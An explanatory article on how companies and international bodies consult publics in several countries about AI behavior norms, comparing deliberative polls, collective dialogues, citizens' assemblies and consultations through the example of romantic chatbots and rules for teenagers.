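# Transnational Public Deliberation on How AI Should Behave

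## What these exercises are and how AI behavior is set

Transnational public deliberation on AI is the practice of asking people in several countries how AI systems should behave, often after they have read about the subject and discussed it. Companies, nonprofits, universities and United Nations bodies have run such exercises since 2020. The questions concern *AI behavior norms*, which are rules or defaults for what an AI system says or does with its users, such as telling them that they are talking to a machine.

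One such norm is whether a chatbot may act as a user's romantic partner. A handful of developers currently decide this, and they have reached different answers. Fortune (2025) described a companion mode that xAI had added to its chatbot Grok, whose characters include a highly sexualized anime persona named Ani. It also pointed to Character.ai and Replika, which market their chatbots as companions. OpenAI has been more restrictive, especially with teenagers.

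### How a developer sets the rule

Some developers publish a *behavior document* that states how their models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is the constitution for its model Claude. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in conversation, and only OpenAI's own messages to the model can override system rules. Defaults rank lower, and outside developers or users can switch them off by saying so. Guidelines rank lowest and give way even to context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

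Two of those levels bear on romance. A root rule titled "Respect real-world ties" forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. OpenAI gives the example of a user who confesses romantic feelings for the assistant. It approves a warm reply telling the user that such feelings are fine if they do not harm real-life relationships, and rejects one in which the assistant professes a special connection of its own. A make-believe romance that does not damage an adult user's friendships would therefore arguably be allowed. A separate system-level rule bars erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. Beside that rule, OpenAI noted that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in Crítica, a newspaper in Manaus, Brazil, reported in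 September 2026 that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed the mode and set no release date.

OpenAI's staff write these rules. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from across its departments approves the final version. The company also draws on feedback forms, published criticism and what it calls "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs."

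A written rule does not change a model by itself. The developer uses the document to create training examples and grade the model's answers, then tests the result. The model's behavior never matches the document exactly. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do today. Training can also instill the wrong behavior by accident, and a model that answers correctly in training may still go wrong in kinds of conversation that the training did not cover.

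AI behavior also depends on the product around the model. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers. Its software estimates each user's age and automatically moves anyone who seems to be under 18 into this stricter version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In its initial principles for that age group, from December 2025, OpenAI had asked for extra care with romantic roleplay. Under the updated rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language at all, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had reviewed which cues from a model might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. But Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media had tested the teen version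 extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

A business that builds a service on another company's model can also shape how the model behaves. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), such a business may give Claude a persona and loosen or tighten its defaults within Anthropic's limits, but it may not have Claude deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid fostering reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection, a standard that a companion app could easily fail to meet.

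These choices take effect across borders almost at once. OpenAI began releasing the teen version worldwide on August 18, 2026, and expected full availability in Australia on September 8, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). A family in Lima got the same rule about romance as a family in San Francisco. OpenAI has committed to this uniformity for its own consumer products, where localization may not override anything above the guideline level except to comply with the law. The rule on real-world ties is a root rule, so if most people in a country want a different one, they can seek a national law, use another company's chatbot, or try to change the single text that applies everywhere.

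### Five ways of asking the public

An *opinion poll* counts a sample of people's answers to fixed questions. If the sample matches the population, the poll can show what people think today and how opinion differs between countries. It cannot show what people would think after considering the matter, and many have never considered how a chatbot should respond to a declaration of love. Wording also matters, because a poll question may not match the decision a developer has to make. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that asks people around the world about AI, reports that nearly one person in five finds it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI. That result concerns what people may do, but a developer has to decide whether its product should flirt back by default, only on request, or never. Someone who finds such relationships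 acceptable might still not want the company to offer them.

A *deliberative poll* surveys a representative sample twice, before and after its members read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that Stanford University ran with Meta. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 similar people who answered the surveys but did not take part in the discussion. The researchers treated it as four independent deliberations, one for each country. The method estimates what a public would think if it had time and good information. Most users have neither, so the estimate is a poor forecast of how they will react to a new rule. The estimate also depends on the briefing, since people who had just read about loneliness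 would approach a discussion of romantic relationships with chatbots quite differently from people who had just read about manipulation.

In a *collective dialogue*, participants go online, write answers in their own words and vote on one another's. The organizers then look for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Because people write freely, they can raise points that no survey designer had thought of. But few participants come from any one country. By CIP's count, its round on relationships between people and AI reached around 1,058 people across 70 countries, or about 15 per country. Groups that small can turn up ideas, but they are far too small to show what Kenyans or Koreans in general think.

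A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, selected by lottery, who learn, discuss and agree on recommendations over several sessions. The precedent for a worldwide assembly comes from climate policy. i4policy's *Global Assembly* describes 100 people from 49 countries, speaking 39 languages, who wrote a declaration together. For AI, the research group Connected by Data interviewed specialists and held workshops in 2024 to develop five templates, which The Living Library summarizes. In one template, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. An assembly produces reasons and a text, and it shows whether strangers from very different places can agree on one. It does not show that another hundred people would have written the same text, and with two members per country it cannot measure national opinion.

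A *multistakeholder consultation* is a call for comments from governments, companies, experts, associations and individuals, without a representative sample. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, held one in 2020 on a draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It received more than 800 responses online and organized regional meetings by video. Two Montreal research groups, Mila and Algora Lab, also ran about 50 workshops on the draft, described in Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*. The revised text then went to governments, and 48 member states sent comments, according to UNESCO (2021). Such a consultation brings out the objections that governments and organized groups are likely to press, and it can produce a text that states adopt. It does not measure public opinion, because the respondents select themselves, so a three-to-one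 majority of comments against romantic chatbots, for example, would not show that most people oppose them.

### Three aims

Organizers have more than one reason for consulting the public, and they often cite them without distinguishing between them. The simplest is to learn what people want. CIP's *Global Dialogues* lists creating an open dataset of people's views and informing specific decisions in AI development among the intended uses of its results. This purpose only requires accurate results, so a company could achieve it with a survey it never published.

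Giving a rule legitimacy is harder, because people who dislike the rule need some reason to accept it anyway. Whether they have one depends on who set the agenda, who had a chance to take part and whether anyone must answer for the outcome. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and co-authors, argues that decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people they affect help to shape them. It says participation should bring AI models closer to the public interest, but it counts agency (people's power to understand and decide for themselves) and accountability as separate gains. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That independence would add little to accuracy, but it matters because a company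 that ran a flawless poll on romantic chatbots could still pick the question and ignore the answer.

The United Nations (2026) presented its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, as a response to risks and opportunities that no country can address alone. But a worldwide average is not evidence of agreement between countries. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one country accept romantic chatbots and 20 percent do in another of the same size. The pooled figure is 50 percent, even though the two publics are 60 percentage points apart.

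Countries may not need to agree on some norms. OpenAI already applies a stricter rule on romance to teenagers than to adults within the same product, so it could in principle apply different rules in different countries. Its limit on localization is a policy that the company could change. The case for a common rule is stronger where one country's choice affects another, as it might when AI systems deal with people abroad on a user's behalf.

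### The exercises since 2020

Companies have begun to ask the public about *AI agents*, systems that answer questions and also take actions for a user, such as booking or paying. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a deliberative poll on the subject with partners that included Microsoft, PayPal and Oracle. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the attendance at that diplomatic meeting in Geneva. The numbers of people below are not directly comparable because UNESCO counted responses, the UN counted everyone who took part in a conference, and the two polls with Stanford counted members of a sample.

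| Year | Organizer | People | Countries | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | UNESCO | More than 800 online responses | Open worldwide | Multistakeholder consultation | UNESCO |
| 2020 | Mila and Algora Lab, for UNESCO | 611 | 54 | Workshops within the UNESCO consultation | Montréal Declaration |
| 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545, plus a control group of 1,108 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Deliberative poll | Chang and colleagues |
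| 2025 | CIP, six Global Dialogues | More than 10,000 | More than 70 | Collective dialogue | CIP |
| 2025 | Meta and other companies, with Stanford | 503 | India, United States | Deliberative poll | Meta |
| 2026 | United Nations | 2,200 | More than 100 | Multistakeholder consultation | Global Network Initiative |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a 2024 Meta forum on generative AI. Stanford CDDRL, the center that houses the lab, announced plans for a second industry-wide forum later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Democracy Without Borders reported that a coalition formed at the Paris AI summit hoped to engage 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026 through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll.

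People who work on these exercises disagree about which deserve support. Some favor surveying national samples before and after discussion. Others prefer quick worldwide dialogues that can be repeated several times a year, or consultation through UNESCO and the UN, where governments can turn a text into a commitment. Landemore and others want a global citizens' assembly, while critics doubt that any global exercise should settle norms for AI behavior. Much of the dispute is about whose views count and how much, and who writes the questions. It is also about whether a word like "companion" means the same in Hindi as in Portuguese, and whether people under authoritarian rule can answer candidly. Evidence can partly settle two further questions, whether national views converge after discussion and whether the results have changed any AI system.

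## The case for polling national samples before and after discussion

Deliberative polling is meant to correct a weakness of ordinary polls, which record opinions that many people have barely formed. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method in the late 1980s, directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where Alice Siu is associate director. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which they wrote with others, attributes the weakness to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. One person's view has almost no effect on policy, so most people have little reason to study the question, but they will still give a pollster an answer.

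Open consultations have the opposite fault. Participants may know the subject well, but they tend to be the people with the strongest feelings about it. A deliberative poll is meant to avoid both faults by giving a representative sample information, time and a reason to think.

This argument applies well to AI because so many of the questions are new. "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic," a Brazilian participant in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots told the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run it. A forum on AI glasses in November 2025 shows how much this unfamiliarity can distort a poll. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans whether such glasses should process their surroundings all the time and decide on their own when to record. Before discussion, 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favor, and 27 percent were in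 the middle or had no opinion. Afterward, 73 percent were opposed and the uncommitted share had dropped to 11 percent, while support had barely changed. A company that saw only the first survey might have concluded that a quarter of the public could be persuaded to support the feature.

The argument is that a company writing one rule for millions of people should give more weight to a view that has survived counterarguments than to one formed on hearing a pollster's question. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues, in Stanford's report on the 2023 forum, count unchanged opinions as results too. The argument does not depend on predicting how users will react to a product.

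The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked what this offers people who did not take part. If discussion changes many minds, the final result will differ from what most of the public thinks, and the public may not feel represented by it. Fishkin and his co-authors reply that the sample represents everyone, and that publicizing its reasons could persuade others. They would also like to extend such discussion to the general population. Until that happens, Lafont's objection remains a serious one for a developer. Users who dislike a rule on romantic chatbots will not necessarily accept it just because 400 of their compatriots came to support it after a weekend of discussion.

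### From the first survey to the second

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots shows how the method works. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States from its *opt-in panels*, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Respondents rated proposals about chatbots from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). YouGov also asked them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 said yes.

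The organizers then invited 3,974 of these volunteers to the event and kept 1,502 as the control group. Both groups were volunteers, which matters because people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from people who are not.

Those invited could read a 50-page information pack that explained how chatbots work and introduced the topics. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and an advisory committee had vetted the materials. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that people from universities and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the balance and accuracy of the briefing for the 2025 forum on AI agents. Participants in the forum on AI glasses could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 57 percent of the Americans did.

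The discussions took place by video on October 28 and 29, 2023. Stanford CDDRL's announcements page, *Science and Technology*, lists 166 small groups of about ten people each. None had a human moderator. Siu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that the dream was to have "hundreds of thousands of groups all deliberating at the same time," and that nobody could train enough moderators for that.

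Software moderates the discussion instead. Participants click a button to join a queue and then speak for up to 45 seconds. The platform nudges people who have stayed silent, intervenes when someone is uncivil and takes the group through the proposals in order. To help decide when a topic is finished, it polls the group on whether they have discussed the proposal enough and covered the arguments on both sides. Toward the end, it helps them agree on questions for the experts.

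Each day's small-group discussion led into a plenary session, where a panel of six experts answered questions the groups had voted for. The experts are supposed to disagree, so that participants hear more than one side of a contested point. Afterwards the participants and the control group took the survey again.

### What the control group is for

Opinions about AI can shift in a few weeks for reasons unconnected with the event. To remove such shifts, the researchers use a calculation known as *difference-in-differences*:

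effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

Suppose participants' average rating of a proposal to allow romantic chatbots rises from 4.0 to 5.0. In the same weeks, a popular film about such a romance comes out, and the control group's average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.5. The estimated effect of taking part is the difference between the two gains, 1.0 − 0.3, or 0.7 points. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the film's effect to the event as well.

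The calculation assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount if nobody had deliberated. That is easier to believe when the groups start out alike. They were nearly alike in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where they differed by a statistically significant amount on three, two and one proposals respectively. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. The widest German gap was on letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, which the control group rated at 4.8 and the participants at 3.8. Attendance may explain part of this. Only 39 percent of the people invited across the four countries took part to the end, while 74 percent of the control group completed its second survey, so the participants were more strongly selected for commitment. Subtraction removes the gap at the start, but it does not guarantee that groups with different opinions would have changed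 by the same amount without deliberation.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the event changed opinion on 36 proposals in each of four countries. They found significant effects in 30 of the 144 comparisons: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about seven across all 144. The event did move opinion, but the researchers could not detect an effect on most proposals, and the American count is only slightly higher than chance would produce. The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points relative to the control group.

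When discussion doesn't change people's opinions, an ordinary poll would have produced much the same answer for far less money. The best reply from advocates of polling before and after discussion is that nobody can know in advance which opinions will change. A company about to set a default that will last for years may find it worth paying to learn that people still hold their initial opinions after discussing them.

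The control group also cannot show which part of the event changed participants' views, because participants read a briefing, argued with strangers and listened to experts, while the control group did none of these things. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something like it also rose from 60 to 71 percent between the surveys, so some of the change in their views may have come from using a chatbot rather than from the discussion.

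### From one world sample to separate national ones

Meta's first forum was a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. The company then turned to Stanford for a far larger one. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta announced a deliberative poll on behavior in closed virtual-reality spaces, which people enter by invitation or membership. The question was whether a platform's owner should police bullying and harassment there or leave the members alone.

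Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* describes a December 2022 event in which more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries deliberated in 23 languages on an agenda of 56 proposals. Fourteen survey firms recruited the participants, and a control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires. The researchers weighted the answers to represent the world's social media users as one population, with China as the main exception.

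Participants came to favor more supervision, as long as the penalties stayed mild. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. After discussion, 78 percent wanted the creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a course in moderation, up from 67 percent, but only 43 percent would have removed such spaces. These figures compare participants' answers before and after discussion, without subtracting changes in the control group. Participants' scores on a nine-question knowledge test also rose by about ten percentage points, and 82 percent said they would recommend that Meta use this kind of event to make decisions.

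Meta now describes the forum as a pilot that established proof of concept. The forum did show that people in 32 countries could go through the same process within a few weeks. Its headline figures, however, combine all the countries. Those figures are useful to a company that wants one worldwide rule, but they don't show whether the people of any given country supported it.

For its forums on AI, Meta chose fewer countries and Stanford reported on each separately. In 2023 participants deliberated with people from their own country in their own language, Brazilians in Portuguese and Germans in German, for example. Each country had its own sample and control group, so Stanford counts the event as four independent deliberations. With this design, each country's result stands by itself, and a shift that appears in several countries is less likely to be an accident of one sample.

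It also limits the sense in which the deliberation was transnational. The countries shared an agenda, a platform and a sponsor, but their citizens did not meet. Spaniards never had to answer an American's argument about free speech, and Germans never heard why so many Brazilians wanted chatbots to draw on local sources. This is a shortcoming for anyone who thinks a common rule requires people to exchange reasons across borders.

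The October 2024 forum used the same design in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants discussed AI agents instead of chatbots, and considered how far an agent should act on its own initiative and tailor itself to its user. Chang and colleagues report nearly 900 participants and a control group of 1,033, and again treat the countries as independent deliberations. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic and considered 19 proposals, half as many as the year before.

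Two forums followed in November 2025, both in India and the United States. One was Meta's own, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The other was the first backed by several companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. It covered AI agents, including which tasks people would give them and what safeguards they would want. By sharing a forum, companies that face the same question can consult one public instead of each commissioning a poll with its own wording.

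The table uses participant numbers from Meta. The last column gives the sampling error around a result of 50 percent in a country of average size, assuming a simple random sample. Results from opt-in panels are less certain than this error suggests.

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Average per country | Sampling error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, bullying in virtual reality | 32 | 6,488 | 203 | ±7 |
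| 2023, chatbots | 4 | 1,545 | 386 | ±5 |
| 2024, AI agents | 5 | 887 | 177 | ±7 |
| 2025, AI agents, six companies | 2 | 503 | 252 | ±6 |
| 2025, wearables | 2 | 550 | 275 | ±6 |

With samples of this size, a forum can distinguish a country where 80 percent favor a rule from one where 50 percent do, but it cannot reliably distinguish 55 percent from 50 percent.

No public sign had appeared by early December 2026 that the second industry-wide forum, planned for that year, had taken place. Meta's list of forums, updated on June 5, ends with 2025, as does the list in *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July symposium for industry and researchers. The forum could have taken place later in the year, since the lab held its three previous rounds on AI in October or November.

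### A weekend on an automated platform

Critics can fairly object that a weekend is too short. The 2023 forum had two sessions of about three hours each to cover 38 proposals. Even without subtracting time for the expert panels, that is less than ten minutes per proposal, or less than a minute per person in a group of ten. Participants probably could not work through the case for and against romantic chatbots at that pace. The 2024 forum halved the number of proposals, which helps only somewhat. A citizens' assembly would allow far more time.

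A longer event would also make the sample less representative, because more people would drop out. Barely four in ten invited volunteers completed the 2023 forum, which took only one weekend, and a process that took five would lose more. By keeping the event short, the lab gives up some depth to keep the sample closer to the public.

There is also evidence that a short event has lasting effects. In 2021 Fishkin, Siu and their colleagues ran a deliberative poll on climate and energy in the United States, on the same platform, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, just before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers surveyed both groups again. Participants who gave climate more importance were more likely to want the Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed hardly any such link. The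 researchers ran the same test on crime and on democracy, which the event had not covered, and found no difference between the groups. A weekend of discussion seems to have led people to connect their views on climate with their vote.

That is impressive for an online event, but the result does not carry over directly to norms for AI behavior. American parties take opposite positions on climate and argue about it constantly, which gives people reasons to keep thinking about it. Few voters get such reminders about how a chatbot should respond to flattery. The result makes it plausible that opinions formed at an AI forum could last, but surveying participants a year after such a forum would be a better test.

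Other doubts concern the software. A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an online publication, watched several groups at the 2023 forum. In one, the first speaker had no objection to chatbot romance and cited the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy but, on reflection, thought it might do less harm than prostitution. But a disembodied voice announced the topics, and many participants did not realize that they could end their 45-second turns early, so the group sat in silence until the time ran out. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges. A human moderator could have quickly dealt with both problems.

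The time limit also stops a confident talker from taking over, but it makes a long or hesitant argument difficult. A group cannot rewrite a badly drafted proposal, because the second survey has to repeat the first. Fishkin and his co-authors argue that the platform helps a group moderate itself, and they report that participants rate it at least as highly as events with human moderators. At the 2022 forum, 78 percent thought that members of their group had taken part about equally, and 73 percent thought that the platform had tried to make sure opposing arguments were heard. These are good scores, but they come from people who stayed to the end, and participants may enjoy a discussion without noticing which arguments never came up.

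In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) checked the polls' results in a different way. They had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from four of Stanford's American deliberative polls, including the US part of the 2023 forum, with one of six AI chatbots for an average of ten minutes. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in these conversations, and there was no such pattern among people who talked to the chatbot about travel instead. This is evidence against the suspicion that the polls' results come from group pressure or quirks of the platform, since the chatbot users had no group and never saw the platform. It does not rule out a shared slant, because the chatbots and the writers of the briefings may favor the same arguments.

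If ten minutes with a chatbot moves average opinion in roughly the same direction as a deliberative poll does, a company might wonder why it should pay to assemble hundreds of people for a weekend. One answer is that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by about 0.3 points on the 11-point scale in the deliberative polls, but did not change after the conversations with chatbots.

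## The case for quick, repeated worldwide surveys and dialogues

Stanford held a forum on AI agents in November 2025 and planned another for late 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI issued two sets of rules on romance for teenagers, one in December 2025 and one in August 2026. A yearly event would have missed both decisions, but a survey repeated every two months could have gathered public views on the question about four times between them.

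OpenAI revises the Model Spec when its models gain new abilities, when it launches products and when people report problems, so people surveyed once a year may be judging a product that has already changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* applies this case for speed to AI agents. Companies are already releasing agents, and with each release they decide how much leeway an agent has, whether or not anyone has asked the people it serves.

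Answers also don't have to be as good when surveys are quick and repeated. A developer choosing a default this month can use a rough answer now, and the next round can correct it if it turns out to be wrong. This works only if each round is cheap and its results bear on something a developer can change, such as a model's reply to a particular request. The argument doesn't require half an hour online to be as good as a weekend of discussion.

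### From ten grants to a standing survey

The idea took shape in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 to design and test democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The winners tested methods ranging from video discussions to a system in which people spread voting tokens across the statements they cared about most.

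Many of the teams found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a good process should reach people's more stable values and recur often enough to detect real changes. But if opinion changes within a day, a single quick survey may record a passing mood, and a company that rewrote a default after each survey would be reacting to noise. Repeating a survey helps only if comparable people answer the same question each time.

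One of the ten teams built the process that later worldwide dialogues drew on. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs with the US public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. In each run, 200 to 300 people learned about the issue and used Remesh, an online platform for group discussions, to write down their views. The AI model GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into 30 or 40 draft clauses. The organizers picked 7 to 15 of these, experts revised them, a second group from the public commented, and about 1,000 more people voted on the result.

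A run took two weeks, and recruiting participants cost about $10,000. Konya and colleagues compare this with citizens' assemblies, which can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75 to 81 percent. Even on vaccines, at least 72 percent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents approved.

These figures are high for such a divisive subject, but the process builds a policy from statements people already agree on. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly handle questions that someone must decide even though there is no consensus. Whether a chatbot may return an adult's declaration of love could well be such a question.

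After the grants, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In 2023 and 2024, CIP ran a series of assemblies for "committed audiences", its term for organizations that promised to take the public's views into account, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It then set up Global Dialogues as a permanent channel that any lab, government or charity could use by submitting a question.

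### How a dialogue measures agreement

For each round of Global Dialogues, Prolific, a company with a large opt-in panel, recruits about 1,000 people and tries to match each region's share of the world's population, such as 8.5 percent for Southeast Asia. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study that Prolific published, describes 30-minute sessions in seven languages. Going from designing the questions to the first results takes one to two weeks. Banks puts the usual time for global research on this scale at three to six months, though Prolific has an obvious interest in the comparison.

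Some questions are fixed-choice and others are open. On the open ones, participants vote on other people's answers, translated where necessary, by saying whether they agree with an answer or which of two they prefer. Nobody could vote on a thousand answers, so Remesh's software predicts the missing votes from the votes people did cast and the wording of the answers. If people who usually vote like a participant in Nairobi agreed with an answer she never saw, the software will probably count her as agreeing too. A published figure of 60 percent agreement therefore combines actual and predicted votes.

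The platform can break agreement down by region, age, religion and other groups. To find common ground, Konya and colleagues rank answers by what they call bridging agreement, which is the lowest level of agreement in any group:

bridging agreement = min(agreement in group 1, agreement in group 2, …, agreement in group N)

Suppose organizers ask equal numbers of participants in three regions how a chatbot should reply when an adult says "I love you," then compare the regions' answers.

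| Answer | Region A | Region B | Region C | Average | Bridging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play along if the user wants it to | 90% | 85% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| Be kind, but say that it is a machine | 70% | 66% | 62% | 66% | 62% |

The first answer would win an ordinary majority count, but the second has the higher bridging score because no region rejects it. That suits a company that wants one rule people everywhere can tolerate.

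The score depends on how the organizers divide people. If they sorted the same participants by age, the first answer might have solid support in every group and rank first. Adding another group can lower an answer's score but never raise it, so a long list of groups favors answers that hardly anyone could object to, and a developer may learn very little from them.

### What the rounds have found

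CIP's 2025 index, *How the World Lives with AI*, covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, but elsewhere CIP has given a total of more than 10,000 for six rounds. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists between 971 and 1,280 people for each of the first seven rounds, for a total of 7,522. Hadfield works at CIP, and this round-by-round count is more reliable than the other two totals.

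Much of the index is about how people live with AI. Two-thirds of participants used it for emotional support at least once a month, and 15 percent did so daily. Other answers are closer to norms a developer could adopt. While 54 percent found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, only 11 percent would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Participants were much stricter about children. Although 81 percent saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87 percent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. Seventy-three percent supported actively discouraging attachment, a finding that a company could use directly when writing rules for teenagers.

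The index's headline figure on trust is harder to interpret. CIP writes that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but Banks reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot and 30 percent trusted their representatives in the first three rounds. Someone who trusts both equally would count toward Banks's 58 percent but not CIP's.

The sixth round, on AI agents, gave developers more specific results. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten participants wanted an agent to ask before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical decisions, even if that made it slower. Among people who used AI at work every day, 94 percent wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake. Three-quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for an AI's financial errors were very important. A developer could reasonably conclude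 that its payment agent should ask first by default, but it would still have to decide whether to include small purchases, such as a $3 bus ticket.

CIP passed these findings to the industry-wide forum that Stanford ran a few weeks later. The two methods work well together here because a quick worldwide survey can show which questions matter, and people can then examine them at a slower event.

The eighth round, in 2026, covered the wealth that AI might create. This is a question of economic policy and bears on AI behavior only indirectly, but the round shows what open answers can add. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked to imagine a future in which AI handles most tasks, 52 percent preferred a society that guarantees jobs and 39 percent preferred one that guarantees an income. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46 percent chose the reason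 that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent chose payment for the use of people's data.

A poll could have produced those percentages, but the votes on written answers also showed that people disagreed more about the reasons for preferring jobs than about the preference itself. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income would lead to dullness, violence and a loss of meaning. Agreement with that answer was 74 percent in Western Asia and 10 percent among Buddhists. The figure for Buddhists is uncertain, because a sample of this size probably includes few of them and some of their votes were predicted rather than cast.

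CIP repeats a core set of questions to track opinion over time. The share of respondents who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives has barely changed. It was 37 percent in the 2025 index and 38 percent in both the sixth and eighth rounds. Similar results from fresh samples make it less likely that any one result was a fluke, although repetition would not remove a bias that all the samples share.

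Detecting a change is harder. If each round were a simple random sample of 1,000 people, opinion would have to move by more than about four percentage points between two rounds to be distinguishable from chance. Weighting the answers to match the world's population raises that threshold. Hadfield and Konya calculate that, after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round is only as informative as a random sample of 189 people. With a sample that small, even a nine-point change could be due to chance. The rounds can therefore detect a large shift in world opinion, but the month-to-month changes that help to justify frequent surveys will often be too small to detect. Results for single countries are even less precise.

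### Asking people to rank a model's answers

Most developers cannot turn a percentage directly into training data. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to solving that problem. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests a user might make, with four possible answers to each. It generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best response, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and gave their reasons. They also rated a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own. Participants didn't have to read the long Model Spec, and OpenAI learned what they wanted in particular cases.

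The company then built a "Model Spec Ranker" by instructing GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

OpenAI's announcement gives no formula for that figure. The usual way to compare two rankings is to count the pairs they put in the same order. Four answers make six pairs. If a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the Ranker ranks them A, C, B, D, they disagree only about B and C, so they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent. Random rankings would agree on half, on average. If OpenAI used this method, 80 percent means that a typical participant and the Ranker agreed on nearly five of every six pairs.

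This agreement is limited evidence of public support for the Model Spec because the Ranker is an imperfect stand-in for the document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection might have produced a different average.

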